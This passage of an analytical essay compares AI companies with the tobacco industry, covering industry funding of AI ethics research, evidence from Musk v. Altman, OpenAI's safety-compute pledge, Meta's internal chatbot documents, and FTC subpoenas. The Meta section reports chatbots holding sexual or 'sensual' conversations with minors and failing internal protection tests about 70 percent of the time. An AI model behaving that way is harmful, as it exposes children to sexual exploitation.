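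| AI ethics, any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97 percent | 65 to 98 percent |

The 97 percent figure covers only 33 people, and a single internship was enough to count. Professors were placed in the ethics group if they had written even one paper on ethics or fairness since 2015. Direct funding was equally common among ethics researchers and AI researchers in general, at 58 percent. The companies therefore don't seem to have singled out people who study AI's harms in the way the tobacco industry sought out sympathetic scientists.

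Abdalla and Abdalla go beyond their data when they write that 58 percent of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money". Their figure counts people who had received money at some point, and leaves out the 16 whose funding they couldn't establish. They didn't test whether professors with ties to Big Tech reached different conclusions, so they can't tell whether the money influenced professors' views or went to professors who already agreed with the companies.

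Williams (2021) reports in *The paper has been very divisive* that academics at another conference had rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". That is unfair to the argument, because the brothers say they can't prove any intention to influence academia without internal documents like those from the tobacco lawsuits. But they also admit using tobacco to provoke a "negative gut reaction", and they named the paper after a covert programme, which encourages people to read it as alleging a conspiracy.

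Other critics told Mohamed Abdalla that researchers know who pays them and can still criticise their funders. He answers that, in studies from other fields, funding affected results even when everyone knew about it. One review of nutrition research, for example, found that studies paid for entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies with no industry money. But that review looked at companies paying for a particular study, whereas the brothers counted any award during a professor's career, so the effect on the professors they studied could be much smaller.

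The brothers also quote Google's response to a campaign group that criticized its academic funding. Google dismissed the criticism because the group took money from Oracle, a rival. By that reasoning, people should also be wary of research that Google funds. Mohamed Abdalla discloses that he once interned at Google, which would put him in the paper's "any tie" category.

### Newer figures on industry funding

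Later studies cover far more research, but they count papers instead of professors. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues, 2025) looked for company funding in the acknowledgements of papers from ten leading AI conferences. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) counted papers on language technology with at least one author from a company.

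| What counts as a tie | Papers | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Company funding named in the paper | 49,811 from AI conferences, 1998 to 2022 | 4 percent in 2016, 11 percent in 2020, 9 percent in 2022 |
| An author who works for a company | 58,687 on language technology, 2000 to 2024 | 28 percent overall, more than a third in 2024 |

These shares are much lower than the ones in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, mainly because a professor who took one grant from Google may have written many papers without its help. Public and nonprofit bodies funded 51 percent of the conference papers between 2018 and 2022, about five times as many as companies did. But authors don't always name their funders, so Gnewuch and Ruas treat their figures as a minimum. Their data also stop in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. Company-funded papers had more influence than their share of the total, since 12 percent were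 highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding.

Bosten and Kleinberg stress that a company affiliation doesn't show that a paper is biased. For tobacco, researchers have also checked whether industry ties go with different conclusions. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero reported that 94 percent of review articles by authors with tobacco ties concluded that second-hand smoke was harmless, compared with 13 percent of other reviews. A similar comparison of what papers conclude about AI's harms would be more informative than another count of ties.

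Tobacco and AI companies also differ in the research they chose to fund. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, the lawyers who controlled tobacco research money refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. AI companies fund research that assumes AI is dangerous, as OpenAI did with its grants for work on controlling more capable systems. Google has supported a University of Toronto chair in AI named after Geoffrey Hinton, despite his warnings about AI. This money could still tilt research towards future dangers and technical remedies, as critics of safety funding argue.

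Undisclosed ties are a problem in policy debates too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that industries have often delayed regulation by demanding more evidence. It criticises an article favouring evidence-based AI policy because five of the article's 17 authors hadn't disclosed ties to companies. One of the five was Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of World Labs, who also helped lead the California report.

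### Do AI companies hide what they know?

The largest set of internal AI company documents comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he accused of betraying its charitable purpose. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists emails going back to 2015. That June, six months before OpenAI's launch, Altman sent Musk a plan for an AI laboratory in which safety would be a leading requirement. What Altman wrote privately matches OpenAI's later public warnings. But Musk already feared AI and Altman wanted his support, so the email was partly a pitch.

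Another email does conflict with OpenAI's public image, though on openness rather than danger. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building advanced AI. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. In a private diary from 2017 that also became public, Brockman asked himself what would get him to a billion dollars. That is good evidence of a financial motive, but someone can have that motive and still believe that AI is dangerous.

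At the trial, one of Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves and failed to prioritise safety (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). An OpenAI employee testified that Musk himself had once called him a "jackass" for challenging him over AI safety. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU). None of the best-known exhibits shows an executive privately dismissing the dangers of AI. This is only weak evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the lawyers were looking for documents about money and control.

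Former employees have described a different gap, between what OpenAI promised for safety research and what it provided. In July 2023 the company said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to controlling AI systems smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team doing this work never received that much. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This resembles the tobacco companies' broken promise of research in their "Frank Statement". These accounts suggest that OpenAI did less about the danger than it said it would, but not that its leaders thought the danger was imaginary.

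The complaint about AI and jobs is closer to the older one that tobacco and oil companies buried their research. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for that reason. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't compare any unpublished findings with what the company says about jobs.

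Leaks show that Google tried to influence research. Reuters reported in 2020 that managers had told Google's scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some papers on its technology, which conflicts with the idea that Google's researchers publish whatever they find. Williams describes another leaked document from that year, in which Google planned to use "academic allies" against European competition rules. That document shows what Google intended, and most charges against AI companies lack such evidence, but it concerns advertising markets and has little to do with AI risk.

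### Meta's chatbots and minors

The closest parallel to the tobacco papers comes from Meta, which has warned about extinction less prominently than OpenAI or Anthropic. In January 2026 a New Mexico court released internal documents from the state's child safety lawsuit. They allegedly show that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned could engage in sexual interactions (Reuters, *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, 2026). Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, had warned colleagues that sexualised companions could become the main way teenagers used the product. According to TMJ News, employees also wrote that Meta had rejected proposals to let parents switch off its generative AI features for minors.

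Meta was more reassuring in public. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would have sexual conversations with minors, a spokesperson denied that the company had overlooked protections for young people, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. That August, leaked rules showed that Meta had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children.

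At the trial, the computer scientist Damon McCoy cited Meta's own tests, in which its chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70 percent of the time (*Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*). Companies usually design such tests to provoke failures, so ordinary conversations would probably go wrong much less often, but the results still gave Meta evidence of a serious weakness.

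Meta replies that the state presented the documents selectively, and that Zuckerberg had directed that explicit content shouldn't be available to minors. If Meta is right, he disagreed with his staff about romantic role play and parental controls but didn't knowingly approve sexual chats with children. The documents are fairly strong evidence that Meta's public message contradicted what it knew privately. The reported excerpts don't include a plan to mislead parents, so nothing in them so far matches the tobacco memos on creating doubt.

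Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026) reports that New Mexico asked the jury for more than $2 billion in penalties. The jury found against Meta and set the penalties at $375 million. But the case was mainly about Facebook and Instagram, so the verdict is weak evidence of what jurors thought of the chatbots.

Meta's employees had made similar complaints about other products. Frances Haugen leaked research on Instagram's effects on teenagers in 2021. More recently, four whistleblowers gave Congress documents about children using virtual reality headsets. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report the whistleblowers' allegations that Meta deleted evidence of harm and that its lawyers told researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta answered that it would have deleted such material only to protect minors' privacy. If the second allegation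 is true, later investigators may find few incriminating studies because lawyers kept staff from doing them.

### What the Federal Trade Commission could find

The FTC can demand internal documents without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. On October 14, 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026). These details come from one unnamed person, who said that demands to other AI organisations would follow. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026).

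CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes the investigation as a consumer protection matter. Under consumer protection law, a company's statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. The FTC generally doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. If a company advertised a chatbot as safe for teenagers a month after its own tests showed the opposite, the FTC could have a case even if the person who wrote the advertisement never saw the tests.

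The incident and marketing documents would let investigators compare what a company knew with what it told customers. Investigators could find that incidents were worse than the company admitted, which would strengthen the tobacco comparison. They could also find a marketing plan that used talk of catastrophe to make the product seem powerful, which would support the theory that the warnings are advertising. Testimony could help explain why executives chose a message, and the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's leaders on October 26 (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

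The FTC has its own interests. Its chairman had already voiced suspicion of AI companies' motives, and President Trump dismisses their warnings. News of the demand for testimony came out on the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, but the timing is equally weak evidence of the FTC's motives and Anthropic's.

The public may never see most of what the FTC collects, because the agency normally keeps such documents confidential. Companies can also withhold communications with their lawyers. The FTC's 20-page demand to OpenAI in 2023 became public only because the *Washington Post* obtained a copy. If the FTC settles, it may publish little more than its complaint, unless the settlement requires the companies to release documents, as the tobacco settlements did. Trials reveal more, as when New Mexico made Meta's chatbot documents public by taking the company to court. California's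 suit against OpenAI could do the same for the incidents that the company hasn't disclosed.
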